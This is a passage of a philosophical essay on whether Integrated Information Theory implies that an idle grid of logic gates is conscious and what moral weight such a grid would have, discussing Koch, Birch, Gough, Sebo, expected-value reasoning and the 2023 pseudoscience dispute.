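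| Functional properties (Levy) | Mainly what a mind can do, with some role for experience | Little or none | Some, because of the pain |
| Ethics without sentience (Kammerer) | Something other than phenomenal consciousness | No special status | No special status because of how the pain feels |

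## What would we owe such a system, and how much?

If the grid has moral status, either because any experience is enough or because some states of its gates are painful, it could still have almost no moral weight, or more than every human being alive. IIT's proponents call Φ the quantity of consciousness, so one obvious suggestion is that a being's moral weight rises with its Φ.

### What the theory's proponents have said

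The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who has worked closely with Tononi, comes nearest to making this suggestion. In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, he writes that the larger a system's Φ, the more conscious it is. Discussing trade-offs between different kinds of creature in a podcast interview, Sentientism's *Christof Koch and IIT*, he said that people are vastly more conscious than dogs or fish, and that IIT provides a natural scale for measuring, in principle, how much consciousness an individual has. He called it a *scala naturae*, the old term for a ladder ranking living things from lowest to highest.

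He did not say that a being with twice the Φ counts for twice as much. In the same interview, he said that morality has to minimise the suffering of all creatures that can experience, and later added that we should maximise positive experiences. He is fairly sure he feels vastly more than a bee does, but he stressed that both are sentient. He also said that computers have no moral rights, however intelligent they become, because they are not conscious. This implies that a system must be conscious to have moral rights, but it leaves open whether a conscious system that never suffers has any.

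Koch ends his book *The Feeling of Life Itself* by urging readers to abandon the idea that humans are at the centre of the ethical universe and by recommending vegetarianism. Owen's review of the book, *Conscious Matter and Matters of Conscience*, reports Koch's admission that his "moral ladder based on consciousness" cannot account for things that are not conscious, such as ecosystems. Owen objects that IIT by itself implies only that other creatures are conscious, and that conclusions about their value or rights require a separate ethical theory. Likewise, even a perfect measure of consciousness would not show that a being with more of it matters more.

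Tononi appears to have published nothing about moral weight. His defence of the conscious grid covers what the grid experiences but not how anyone should treat it.

### Some grid outweighs any given person

Under the simplest version of the suggestion, a linear rule, doubling a being's Φ doubles its moral weight. As Aaronson observed, a square grid's score on the older measure grows only as the square root of its number of gates. A grid of 10,000 gates scores 200 bits, and a grid with a million times as many gates scores 200,000, only a thousand times more. If a person's brain scored H bits on this measure, a grid would outweigh that person once it had more than (H/2)² gates. To outweigh a thousand such people, it would need more than a million times that number.

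Nobody can say how big the grid would have to be for its Φ to exceed a person's, because nobody can compute Φ for a human brain, or the ratio between a brain's Φ and a grid's. But if a person's Φ is finite, some grid has a higher one. IIT 4.0 changes the numbers, and a large grid might break up into small complexes. If it remained a single complex, the known upper limits would allow its Φ to grow much faster than the square root of its size, so it might exceed a person's at a far smaller size than square-root growth would imply.

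Robert Nozick described a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from any resource that maximising total welfare would mean sacrificing everyone else to it. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo thinks the best future population might consist of either a few massive beings like Nozick's monster or a huge number of very small ones.

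Unlike the utility monster, which enjoys the resources it takes, a neutral grid enjoys nothing, so giving it more electricity would not make its life better. A linear rule gives the grid enormous moral weight but doesn't specify which interests that weight applies to.

### Caps and content

One could cap moral weights so that no being, not even a giant grid, counts for more than one person. Eleven grids at the cap would still outweigh ten people, however, and the cap needs a justification. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously self-serving" to claim that humans are just above a threshold that gives us priority over all other animals, and that no engineered system could cross a further threshold that gives it priority over us.

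Giving every subject equal weight causes more trouble if IIT is true. Sebo considers it a live possibility that all beings with moral status have an equal stake in life. On this view, the ring of six units described earlier would count as much as a person. Koch suggests, in what he calls pure speculation, that single atoms may have a trace of experience, and he estimates that a human brain contains about 10²⁶ of them. Exclusion prevents the atoms in a person's complex from having experiences of their own, but a rock the size of a brain might contain about 10²⁶ separate subjects, each counting as much as a person.

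A more promising approach bases moral weight on what a being can experience. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss the principle that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for valenced experience. A grid that cannot feel anything good or bad would then have no weight, whatever its size. A rule based on variety, one of the quantities that Barrett and colleagues prefer to a single Φ, would also give an idle grid very little weight.

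The valence principle has startling results when applied to insects. If an insect has one-millionth of a human's capacity for valenced experience, the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects would together have the weight of 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the human population. The principle also doesn't limit the weight of a grid that can feel pain. Nobody knows whether a bigger grid would feel worse pain, but if it did, it would count for more.

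### What is an "amount" of consciousness?

A linear rule makes sense only if there is some quantity that moral weight can be proportional to. Adam Pautz questions whether such a quantity exists, in one of the responses that the journalist John Horgan published in *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* after a workshop on IIT at New York University.

If a grid has ten times your Φ, IIT implies that it has ten times your amount of consciousness, even when you are fully awake. Pautz accepts that a good theory may make weird predictions, but he objects that he doesn't know what this one means. IIT measures the amount of consciousness on a ratio scale with no upper limit, so "ten times as much" should be as meaningful as it is for length.

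Pautz considers several things that "amount" of consciousness could mean. It could mean the number of experiences, or their intensity, which rises when you turn up the radio. But he is sure that IIT's proponents don't think the grid has ten times as many experiences as you, or experiences ten times as intense. It could mean how much information an experience represents, but even the experience of a blank wall rules out infinitely many possibilities. Or it could mean how much of that information a person can access, which is low when they have just woken up. But the grid has no cognitive access, and IIT still gives it a high score. Pautz presents this as a request for clarification. If nobody can answer it, he says, IIT has no clear subject matter.

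Garrett Mindt, a philosopher sympathetic to IIT, replied that consciousness may come in degrees. We already talk this way about other animals, and he would find it odd if consciousness peaked in humans. He may be right, but this supports only an ordering from less to more, and a linear rule also requires knowing how many times more conscious one system is than another.

IIT 4.0 allows a better answer, because its Φ is a sum over distinctions and relations. "Amount" could then mean how much structure an experience has, or roughly how detailed it is. This meaning is reasonably clear, but detail is a poor basis for moral weight. The six-unit lattice described earlier has about 880 times the Φ of the six-unit ring, and it is hard to see why its interests should count 880 times as much. Or suppose someone with a headache looks from an empty sky to a crowded street. Her experience may become much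 more detailed, but her headache doesn't get worse, and she has no greater claim to a painkiller.

Her case depends on how bad the headache feels, and IIT has no scale for that yet. Pautz makes a related point about sound. You can hear five tones as equally spaced in pitch, and he finds it very hard to see how IIT could explain this in terms of nodes, causal powers and Φ. It seems at least as hard to explain why one pain feels twice as bad as another.

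### Building a grid and switching it off

Moral weight has practical consequences only if our actions can make things better or worse for the being that has it. Building a neutral grid would not benefit the grid. If its welfare is always 0, it adds nothing to total welfare.

Someone who thinks that bare experience is good in itself would disagree. Combined with a linear rule, this view implies that we should convert a great deal of matter into grids. Sebo accepts a similar claim about insects, which he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", though his claim concerns pleasure rather than bare experience. On his view, if we had to choose between a population of humans and a population of ants with more total pleasure, we should choose the ants, other things being equal.

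Switching off a neutral grid would not deprive it of pleasure or frustrate any plans. If the operator later restarted it with every gate in the same state, the same cause-effect structure would return. Nothing in the grid would record the gap, and it is unclear what would determine whether the restarted subject was the same one or a new one.

Human sleep raises a similar question. Koch says that in deep sleep the complex in a person's cortex breaks up into many tiny ones, and consciousness vanishes. We don't regard this as death, partly because the person wakes up with the same memories and plans. The grid has neither, so we can't use them to decide whether it has survived, and it is harder to say what it would lose if it hadn't.

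If the grid could feel pain, these verdicts would change. Building it could create a subject that suffered for as long as the power stayed on, and switching it off could be a kindness. The operator would have to know which states were painful, but the theory doesn't yet include a way to identify them.

### Cutting and joining

Because of exclusion, cutting a grid apart or joining it to another may change how many subjects there are. Koch applies the rule to two people whose brains a surgeon gradually wires together. At some point, he says, one more wire would make the combined system more integrated than either brain alone. Both people would disappear, and one new subject with four hemispheres and two mouths would replace them. Koch also thinks that surgically separating the two halves of a brain leaves two conscious minds in one head.

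Wiring together four grids, each 100 gates by 100, can make one grid of 200 by 200. If each original grid was a complex, there were four subjects, each scoring 200 bits on the older measure. If the large grid is also a complex, there is now one subject, scoring 400 bits. Cutting the large grid where the four were joined would restore the original four.

| | Four separate grids | One joined grid |
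|---|---|---|
| Number of subjects | 4 | 1 |
| Highest score | 200 bits | 400 bits |
| Sum of the scores | 800 bits | 400 bits |

On a linear rule, joining the grids halves their total moral weight, even though it removes no gates. If every subject counts equally, the total falls by three-quarters. If only the highest score matters, the moral weight doubles. On this measure, the giant grid is also an inefficient way to produce moral weight, because the same gates would have a higher total score if they were split into many small grids. The reverse could be true under IIT 4.0 if Φ grew faster than the number of gates.

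We can't tell from any of these totals whether joining the grids harmed anyone. In Koch's example, two people lose their separate lives, whereas joining four neutral grids would only replace four experiences of an empty expanse with one of a larger expanse. If ending a neutral experience harms nobody, joining neutral grids harms nobody either.

Joining a grid to a person could seriously harm the person. Suppose that the grid and part of the person's cortex together had a higher φ_s than the person's own complex. According to IIT's exclusion postulate, the person would then cease to exist as a separate subject. Anyone who accepts IIT therefore has a reason to avoid joining them, even if grids have no moral status.

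### A small chance of an enormous score

So far we have assumed that IIT is true. A common way to deal with doubt about this is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best expected result.

Suppose that a power shortage forces an operator to choose between a very large grid and a hospital where 500 patients will die without electricity. She thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that strong IIT is true and the grid is a single complex. Since nobody can calculate the ratio, she simply assumes that the grid's Φ would be 10 billion times a person's. On a linear rule, its expected weight is

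0.001 × 10,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 people.

If she treats switching off the grid as a loss proportional to this weight, she should let the patients die. A lower probability would not resolve the problem, since a larger grid could offset it.

A grid could be highly conscious but have no welfare, so it is a mistake to treat Φ as something the grid stands to lose. The operator should therefore include the probability that the grid's experience has valence and the probability that its feelings strengthen in proportion to Φ. Suppose she estimates each at 1 in 100.

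| Assumption | Calculation | Expected stake, in people |
|---|---|---|
| Φ alone determines what is at stake | 0.001 × 10¹⁰ | 10,000,000 |
| There is a 1 in 100 chance of valence | 10,000,000 × 0.01 | 100,000 |
| There is also a 1 in 100 chance that feelings scale with Φ | 100,000 × 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Pleasure and pain are also equally likely and equally strong | 1,000 × (½ − ½) | 0 |
| The grid certainly has no welfare that can change | 10,000,000 × 0 | 0 |

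The two extra probabilities reduce the stake by a factor of 10,000, but the grid still outweighs the hospital. A grid with 10,000 times the score would bring the stake back to 10 million people, although it would need 100 million times as many gates.

Uncertainty about whether the feelings are good or bad can instead reduce the expected stakes to nothing. Switching off the grid might end great joy or great agony, and if both are equally likely, the expected loss is 0. But even with a 51% chance of pleasure and a 49% chance of pain, the expected stake is equivalent to that of 20 people, and it rises as the grid gets bigger.

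If the grid certainly has no welfare that can change, the stake is 0 even if IIT is certainly true. Anyone who still thinks that switching off the grid would wrong it needs to explain how serious the wrong is, and has no obvious reason to make its seriousness proportional to Φ.

### Replies to the swamping argument

Sebo calls a similar calculation about microbes "Pascal's bugging". The chance that microbes are sentient may be tiny, but there are so many of them that their expected interests could still outweigh ours.

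One reply is to ignore very small probabilities. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say that a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming the harm will happen. But the operator's three probabilities multiply to one in 10 million, and it is unclear whether that is small enough to ignore. Any exact cut-off would seem arbitrary.

A cap on moral weight works better here than it did when we assumed that IIT was true. If no being can count for more than one person, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the grid matters gives it an expected weight of at most 0.001 of a person. It would take more than 500,000 such grids to outweigh the hospital. We would still have to justify the cap.

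Sebo relies on practical considerations. We may have special duties to people close to us, and we often know better how to help them. Keeping humanity alive might also allow us to create many more happy beings later. The point about knowledge is especially strong in the hospital case, because the operator knows what the patients need but not what would help the grid. It would no longer apply if someone discovered how to help the grid.

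Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about where such arguments lead. One is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather replace or qualify any ethical principle that implies this. For the grid, the second response seems more reasonable, since the linear rule was never well supported. We can give up that rule without dismissing the interests of insects, which much more plausibly feel pleasure and pain.

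### What precaution would require

Precautionary reasoning could make the swamping problem worse. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong distinguish it from ordinary expected-value reasoning with two examples. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is a good bet, because the expected loss is 10. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 is precautionary in a stricter sense, because the expected loss is only 5. A strictly precautionary operator might therefore protect the grid even when the expected-value calculation favoured the hospital. But she could equally be cautious about the patients. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that an appeal to precaution doesn't settle which mistake to avoid.

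The philosopher Jonathan Birch limits the problem by requiring evidence before precautions apply. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) defines sentience as the capacity for valenced experience. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for us to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system is an "investigation priority" if it falls short of this standard but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and if human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) recommends asking which of these categories a system belongs to, if either, instead of whether it is sentient.

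By these standards, the grid is not a sentience candidate. Birch accepts that researchers can test weak IIT, but he considers strong IIT highly speculative. For practical decisions about brains, he takes seriously a range of theories that require at least a midbrain or something that does the same job. For AI, he looks for signs of the computations that leading theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace. A plain grid has none of these. It also fails his second condition, because nobody can identify a risk to its welfare or design a precaution against such a risk.

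Birch gives a further reason to doubt that a grid feels pain. He considers it unreasonable to attribute pleasures and pains to rocks, because the long evolutionary history of these feelings ties them to the needs of living organisms. A grid has no evolutionary history. A proponent of strong IIT could answer that only a system's present causal structure matters, not its history.

Birch would also keep strong IIT out of most policy discussions, because he thinks there are too many improbable theories with conflicting implications to consider them all. He compares this to organ donation. Some people think all living things are sentient, a view called biopsychism, but doctors may still remove organs from registered donors who are brain-dead. Birch thinks the courts are right to set such speculation aside when lives depend on the decision.

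Farhan Lakhany, a philosopher at San José State University, objects that this approach is less neutral than Birch intends. Birch treats biopsychism as a reasonable view, but he excludes plants and single-celled organisms by demanding evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. If he lowered the standard, all life would qualify and the framework would guide nothing, but keeping it means taking a side on what consciousness is. A proponent of strong IIT could make the same complaint, since the theory's criterion is causal structure, not the presence of a midbrain or a global workspace.

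Birch can accept part of this criticism. He says that calling something a sentience candidate involves a value judgment, and his standard is what we can responsibly act on now rather than what might be true. Someone with strong independent evidence for IIT could reasonably ask him to change his list of candidates.

Even for systems on the list, Birch requires only precautions proportionate to the risk, and he would let panels of informed citizens decide which precautions qualify. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect such panels to favour human interests. They suggest that an unbiased visitor from space who applied Birch's principles might give humans much less priority.

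Under Birch's framework, anyone who built a plain grid would have few obligations for now. He proposes licences for companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating artificial sentience candidates, with a code of good practice that includes transparency. If researchers found credible evidence that certain circuits could feel pain, a company that built large grids might need such a licence and have to disclose how the grids are wired. The framework gives an operator no reason to cut off a hospital's power to keep a grid running.

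## Does the moral conclusion discredit the theory as a guide to ethics?

Birch's framework lets us set the grid aside while we remain unsure about IIT. A critic could go further and argue that the theory must be false because the grid has no moral status:

1. If IIT is true, a large idle grid of logic gates is conscious.
2. Whatever is conscious has moral status.
3. The grid has no moral status.
4. Therefore, IIT is false.

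The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who accepts IIT has to reject at least one of them.

| Premise | Who rejects it | What happens to IIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1. IIT makes the grid conscious | Anyone who thinks a large grid would break up into small complexes | It survives, but the critic can use a smaller system instead |
| 2. Whatever is conscious has moral status | Narrow sentientists such as Singer and DeGrazia, and also Roelofs and Kammerer | Nothing: the grid can be conscious without mattering morally |
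| 3. The grid has no moral status | Wide sentientists who accept IIT | Nothing: the grid matters, though perhaps very little |

Rejecting premise 1 doesn't help the theory much. Albantakis and colleagues calculated that their ring of six copying units is a complex, so the critic can replace the grid with the ring and make the same argument. Premise 2 is much easier to reject, because many philosophers deny it for reasons unrelated to IIT.

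Suppose a critic is 95% sure of premise 1, 50% sure of premise 2 and 90% sure of premise 3. The chance that at least one premise is false could be as high as 5% + 50% + 10% = 65%, so the argument shows only that IIT has at least a 35% chance of being false. Most critics would have put the chance higher than that before hearing the argument.

The critic could restrict premise 2 to pain, since nearly everyone agrees that a being in pain has moral status. But the critic would then have to change premise 1 to the claim that IIT implies some simple circuit feels pain, and IIT has no account of pain from which to derive this.

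It is also hard to find an independent reason for premise 3. Most people who think the grid has no moral status probably assume that it isn't conscious, which is what the critic is trying to show. If the critic appeals instead to the grid's lack of feelings, goals or interests, that is equally a reason to deny moral status to a conscious being that lacks them, and so to reject premise 2. The argument works best for someone who simply finds it obvious that the grid has no moral status.

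### Can a moral intuition be evidence about consciousness?

The same reasoning could have misled people about animals. English crowds once enjoyed watching dogs attack a chained bear, and Parliament banned the practice only in 1835. A spectator who was sure that bears had no moral status, and who thought that every conscious being has it, could have concluded that bears are not conscious. His reasoning would have been valid, but it started from a mistaken moral judgment. People easily make this mistake about creatures that are unlike them or that they want to use.

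Our intuitions may also lead us to see consciousness where there is none. Gough (2024) reports in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status* that the philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks intuitions about which creatures are conscious are worth very little. In Carruthers's view, we believe that many animals are conscious only because we imagine ourselves in their place.

The grid has no face and never moves or cries out, so we would probably feel no sympathy for it even if it were conscious. Since we would also feel none if it were unconscious, our lack of sympathy is not evidence either way.

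People who changed their minds about animals such as the bear could point to the animals' behaviour and to nervous systems like our own, whereas the only evidence that the grid is conscious is a theory. Past mistakes about animals are therefore a reason to give our intuition about the grid little weight, but they don't show that the intuition is wrong.

### The moral option

Joseph Gough, a philosopher at Oxford, gives moral judgments a larger role. On his view, which he calls the "moral option", moral status partly determines which systems are phenomenally conscious, and nothing without moral status can be conscious. Most philosophers who connect the two try to explain moral status in terms of consciousness, so Gough reverses part of the usual explanation. If he is right, premise 2 is true.

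He compares consciousness to democracy. He finds it very plausible that whether a state is a democracy is partly a moral question, although many people think that its procedures and organisation settle the matter. He leaves open how moral facts would help to determine consciousness. They might be among the facts that make a particular system conscious, or they might only fix the criteria for consciousness. In the second case, they would be like facts about how people make tea, which might fix what shape and heat resistance a teapot needs, although a particular teapot meets those criteria through its physical properties alone.

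Gough's main evidence comes from the debate about whether fish feel pain. Researchers on both sides agree that fish have a state that helps them avoid damage, competes with their other motives and responds to painkillers. They disagree about whether fish feel anything in this state. He thinks the disagreement is mostly about how closely, and in which respects, a fish has to resemble a human being.

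One test is whether a fish will accept a significant disadvantage to get a painkiller. Doing so doesn't protect the fish from damage, and may even expose it to more. Gough infers that researchers use the test because they want to know whether the state the painkiller relieves is bad for the fish beyond any damage, which is what matters morally. He concludes that moral considerations already guide the science.

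A simpler explanation is that pain is unpleasant, so researchers looking for pain look for signs that an animal finds something unpleasant. Giving something up to get a painkiller would be such a sign even if unpleasantness had no moral importance. The argument is also weaker for neutral experiences, because it is unclear how moral considerations would help researchers choose a test for whether a fish consciously sees blue.

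Even if we accept the moral option, it doesn't give the critic of IIT a good argument. Gough admits that a "passive perceiver", a being with rich perceptual experience but no feelings, goals or interests, makes no moral demands on us. But he says it still has a kind of moral status, because if it came to have an unpleasant state, that state would matter directly, whereas a similar state in an unconscious system would not.

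In this thin sense, the claim that the grid has no moral status means that an unpleasant state in the grid would not matter directly. That claim is far from obvious, and anyone unsure whether the grid is conscious should be unsure about it too. The critic needs "moral status" to mean the same thing in both premises, and the thin meaning makes premise 2 easier to accept but premise 3 harder to defend.

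Gough's full theory probably excludes the grid. He suggests that a conscious system needs a perspective on the world, perhaps consisting of something like beliefs, and the grid has none. But this requirement isn't a moral one, and proponents of IIT already deny that an experience has to refer to an outside world. They would also reject his claim that to be conscious is to be an appropriate object of a certain kind of empathy, because they hold that an experience exists for itself, whatever anyone else ought to feel about it.

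Gough's paper also raises a bigger problem for strong IIT, which doesn't depend on the moral option. He distinguishes what makes a state conscious from what makes a system conscious. Suppose researchers find a feature that all conscious states in humans have and all unconscious ones lack. A machine could have states with that feature and still not be conscious, because a system might also need something that every human has. Researchers couldn't discover this further requirement by comparing people who are awake with people who are asleep, since both groups meet it. The feature might be integrated information, and the further requirement might be something that a grid lacks.

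### Does calling the grid conscious have to change anything?

Sid K, the commenter on Aaronson's blog who proposed the choice between the grid and the cerebellum, demanded less than Gough did, only that calling something conscious should have some consequence, moral or otherwise. Sid K could find none for the grid.

This is too strict as a condition on meaning. Another commenter, fred, wondered whether people under anaesthetic are unconscious or just form no memories. Suppose a patient has a nightmare during an operation, shows no sign of it and never remembers it. It has no consequences for anyone else, or for her afterwards, but it is still true that she had it, and it was bad for her at the time.

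Sid K's demand is more reasonable as a condition on evidence. If it makes no observable difference whether the grid is conscious, we can't test the claim directly, and any support for it has to come from the theory's success elsewhere. So far, the theory has succeeded only with human brains, where weak IIT explains the results just as well.

### The pseudoscience letter

In September 2023, concerns about how IIT might affect public decisions became part of a public dispute. *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, in Scientific American, reported that 124 scholars had signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, posted online on 15 September. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau began drafting a protest after a public event in New York left the impression that IIT had beaten its rivals, according to the Swedish science magazine Forskning & Framsteg. Lau and his colleagues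 wrote that researchers had a duty to protect the public from misinformation, according to the journalist Carl Zimmer (2025) in *The New York Times*.

According to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023), the signatories feared that taking IIT seriously would harm clinical and ethical decisions, while their opponents feared that calling it pseudoscience would harm the whole field. Chalmers, quoted in ScienceAlert, agreed that IIT has many problems but compared the label to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". In the Blog of the APA's *In defense of scientifically and philosophically (not politically) critiquing neurobiological theories* (2023), a former postdoctoral researcher of Koch's asked critics to use scientific and philosophical arguments instead of political ones.

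About a hundred researchers set out the case more fully in a 2025 commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*. They include Lau, Carruthers, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died before it was published. The co-authors also include Joshua Shepherd, who doubts that bare experience has any value, and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen, who led the 2006 study of the patient who imagined playing tennis.

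In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues object that IIT implies that simple grids of logic gates are conscious even when every gate is inactive. They argue that because this consciousness has no observable consequences, attributing it to a grid is no different from saying that the grid has a soul. Their objection is close to Sid K's, but they use it to argue that the theory is unscientific.

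Their ethical concern is that the public may come to believe that Φ simply is consciousness, although nobody can test this, and that this belief could then have an unjustified influence on law and policy. They list decisions about clinical triage, abortion, the rights of unresponsive patients, and the welfare of insects, AI systems and organoids (small pieces of tissue grown in a laboratory). Abortion is presumably on the list because a theory that requires only the right causal structure might count a fetus as conscious early in development.

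These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they are not evidence that IIT is false. A theory can be true and still make abortion law harder to write. IIT also would not justify the feared policies without a moral premise. A government that accepted both IIT and narrow sentientism could agree that an organoid was conscious and still give it no protection if the organoid could feel neither pleasure nor pain.

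Relying on IIT could also lead people to protect too little. The theory implies that a conventional computer has no large, unified experience, whatever program it runs. If computational functionalists are right, a government that relied on IIT might refuse to protect a conscious AI system. This seems a more serious practical danger than excessive concern for grids, which nobody needs to build.

Klincewicz and colleagues also claim that the theory's core is untestable even in principle, because calculating Φ would mean examining every part of a system at every scale of space and time. Barrett and colleagues agree that nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, but they describe an experiment that tests a central claim of IIT without calculating Φ. The INTREPID research group plans to check whether a person's experience changes when certain inactive neurons are made unable to fire. IIT predicts that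 it will.

The experiment is relevant to an idle grid, whose gates are all inactive but still able to change. A positive result would support the claim that inactive units can contribute to experience. It would not show that they can produce experience by themselves, because the neurons would belong to a brain that was already conscious. The comparison is also imperfect, since real neurons are never completely silent.

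### Two replies

*Nature Neuroscience* published two replies in 2025. In one, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues say that IIT explains the presence and quality of consciousness in objective, testable terms. They see the attack on IIT as a sign of crisis in computational functionalism, which they call the dominant paradigm and which IIT challenges by starting from experience. Zimmer quotes their remark that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact."

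The clash of paradigms helps explain why the two sides react so differently to the grid. Someone who expects consciousness to depend on what a system does will find a conscious idle grid absurd, while someone who starts from the structure of experience may not. But hospitals and governments have to make decisions before the dispute is settled. If experts disagree about something this basic, lawmakers have a reason not to write either paradigm into law, and on this point Klincewicz and colleagues' call for caution still holds despite the reply.

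Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) are more conciliatory. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, they assess the accusation critically and try to draw constructive lessons from it for the field. Seth also co-wrote the 2026 review by Barrett and colleagues, which distinguishes IIT's successes from its unsolved problems.

### True but unhelpful, or false but useful

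Whether IIT is true is a separate question from whether it is a good guide to ethics. Even if it is true, an engineer who accepts it still can't tell which of her devices are conscious, or whether any of them feels pain.

Better mathematics might let a theorist identify which simple physical systems are conscious. To know how to treat them, she would also need an account of which structures feel good or bad, and a moral theory that explains why those feelings matter.

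Even if IIT is false as a universal theory, doctors could still use the perturbational complexity index to help assess unresponsive patients. They need to know how reliably it distinguishes conscious from unconscious human beings, and that doesn't depend on whether systems of logic gates are conscious.

Klincewicz and colleagues accept that this kind of research is scientific and may be important in practice. But they deny that it supports IIT, because almost any sensible measure of complexity would probably be higher in people who are awake. They also warn that wakefulness and coma differ in many ways besides consciousness. If an index partly tracks one of these other differences, it could give the wrong answer for a patient who is conscious but unusual in that respect.

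The theory's mathematics does not rule this out. Barrett and colleagues report that when researchers tried several proposed substitutes for Φ on simple simulated systems, the same change often raised some measures and lowered others. A hospital should therefore judge an index by how well it has worked with patients, not by how closely it follows IIT.

### Would "proto-consciousness" solve the problem?

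Barrett and colleagues suggest that people who dislike the idea that consciousness is almost everywhere could use "proto-consciousness" for the tiny complexes that, according to IIT, fill most of space. The word "consciousness" would then apply only above a certain level of complexity, and only to experiences with contents at least minimally comparable to those of, for example, an ordinary waking moment in a healthy adult. They say this could have ethical benefits, such as calming fears that people will attribute moral status and rights too widely, and cite the commentary by Klincewicz and colleagues as an example of those fears.

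Aaronson made a similar suggestion in 2014, half as a joke. He proposed "paradigm-case consciousness" for what people ordinarily mean by the word and "IIT consciousness" for what the theory measures. On this distinction, what IIT measures could be something entirely different from consciousness in the ordinary sense. Barrett and colleagues instead treat proto-consciousness as a lesser form of consciousness.

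In philosophy, "proto-conscious" often describes something that has no experience itself but can help produce experience. If Barrett and colleagues mean this, they are changing the theory, because strong IIT implies that every complex has an experience, however slight. They would then need to explain how experience begins once a structure becomes complex enough.

They describe proto-consciousness as a minimal form of experience, which suggests that they mean the term only as a new name for such experience. If so, the critic can restate the moral argument using the new term: IIT implies that the grid is proto-conscious, whatever is proto-conscious has moral status, and the grid has no moral status. Wide sentientists will accept the second premise because proto-consciousness is still experience, and narrow sentientists will reject it as before.

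It is also unclear which term applies to a large grid. Barrett and colleagues say that an idle grid has only minimal consciousness, which suggests that the lesser term applies. But they introduce that term for tiny complexes with almost no content, and a large grid could have an enormous number of distinctions and relations. They would have to specify which kind of complexity counts and how much of it is enough.

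The new vocabulary could still help in public debate. If a newspaper reports that a circuit is "conscious", many readers will assume that it has thoughts and feelings and deserves protection. If the circuit's experience is in fact empty and neutral, "proto-conscious" is less likely to mislead them.

The new sense of "conscious" could do harm if officials used it to decide who deserves protection. Complexity and resemblance to a healthy adult are poor tests of whether a being can suffer. If a simple circuit could feel a single constant pain and nothing else, its experience might be too simple to count as "conscious" in this sense, but the pain would still be bad for it.
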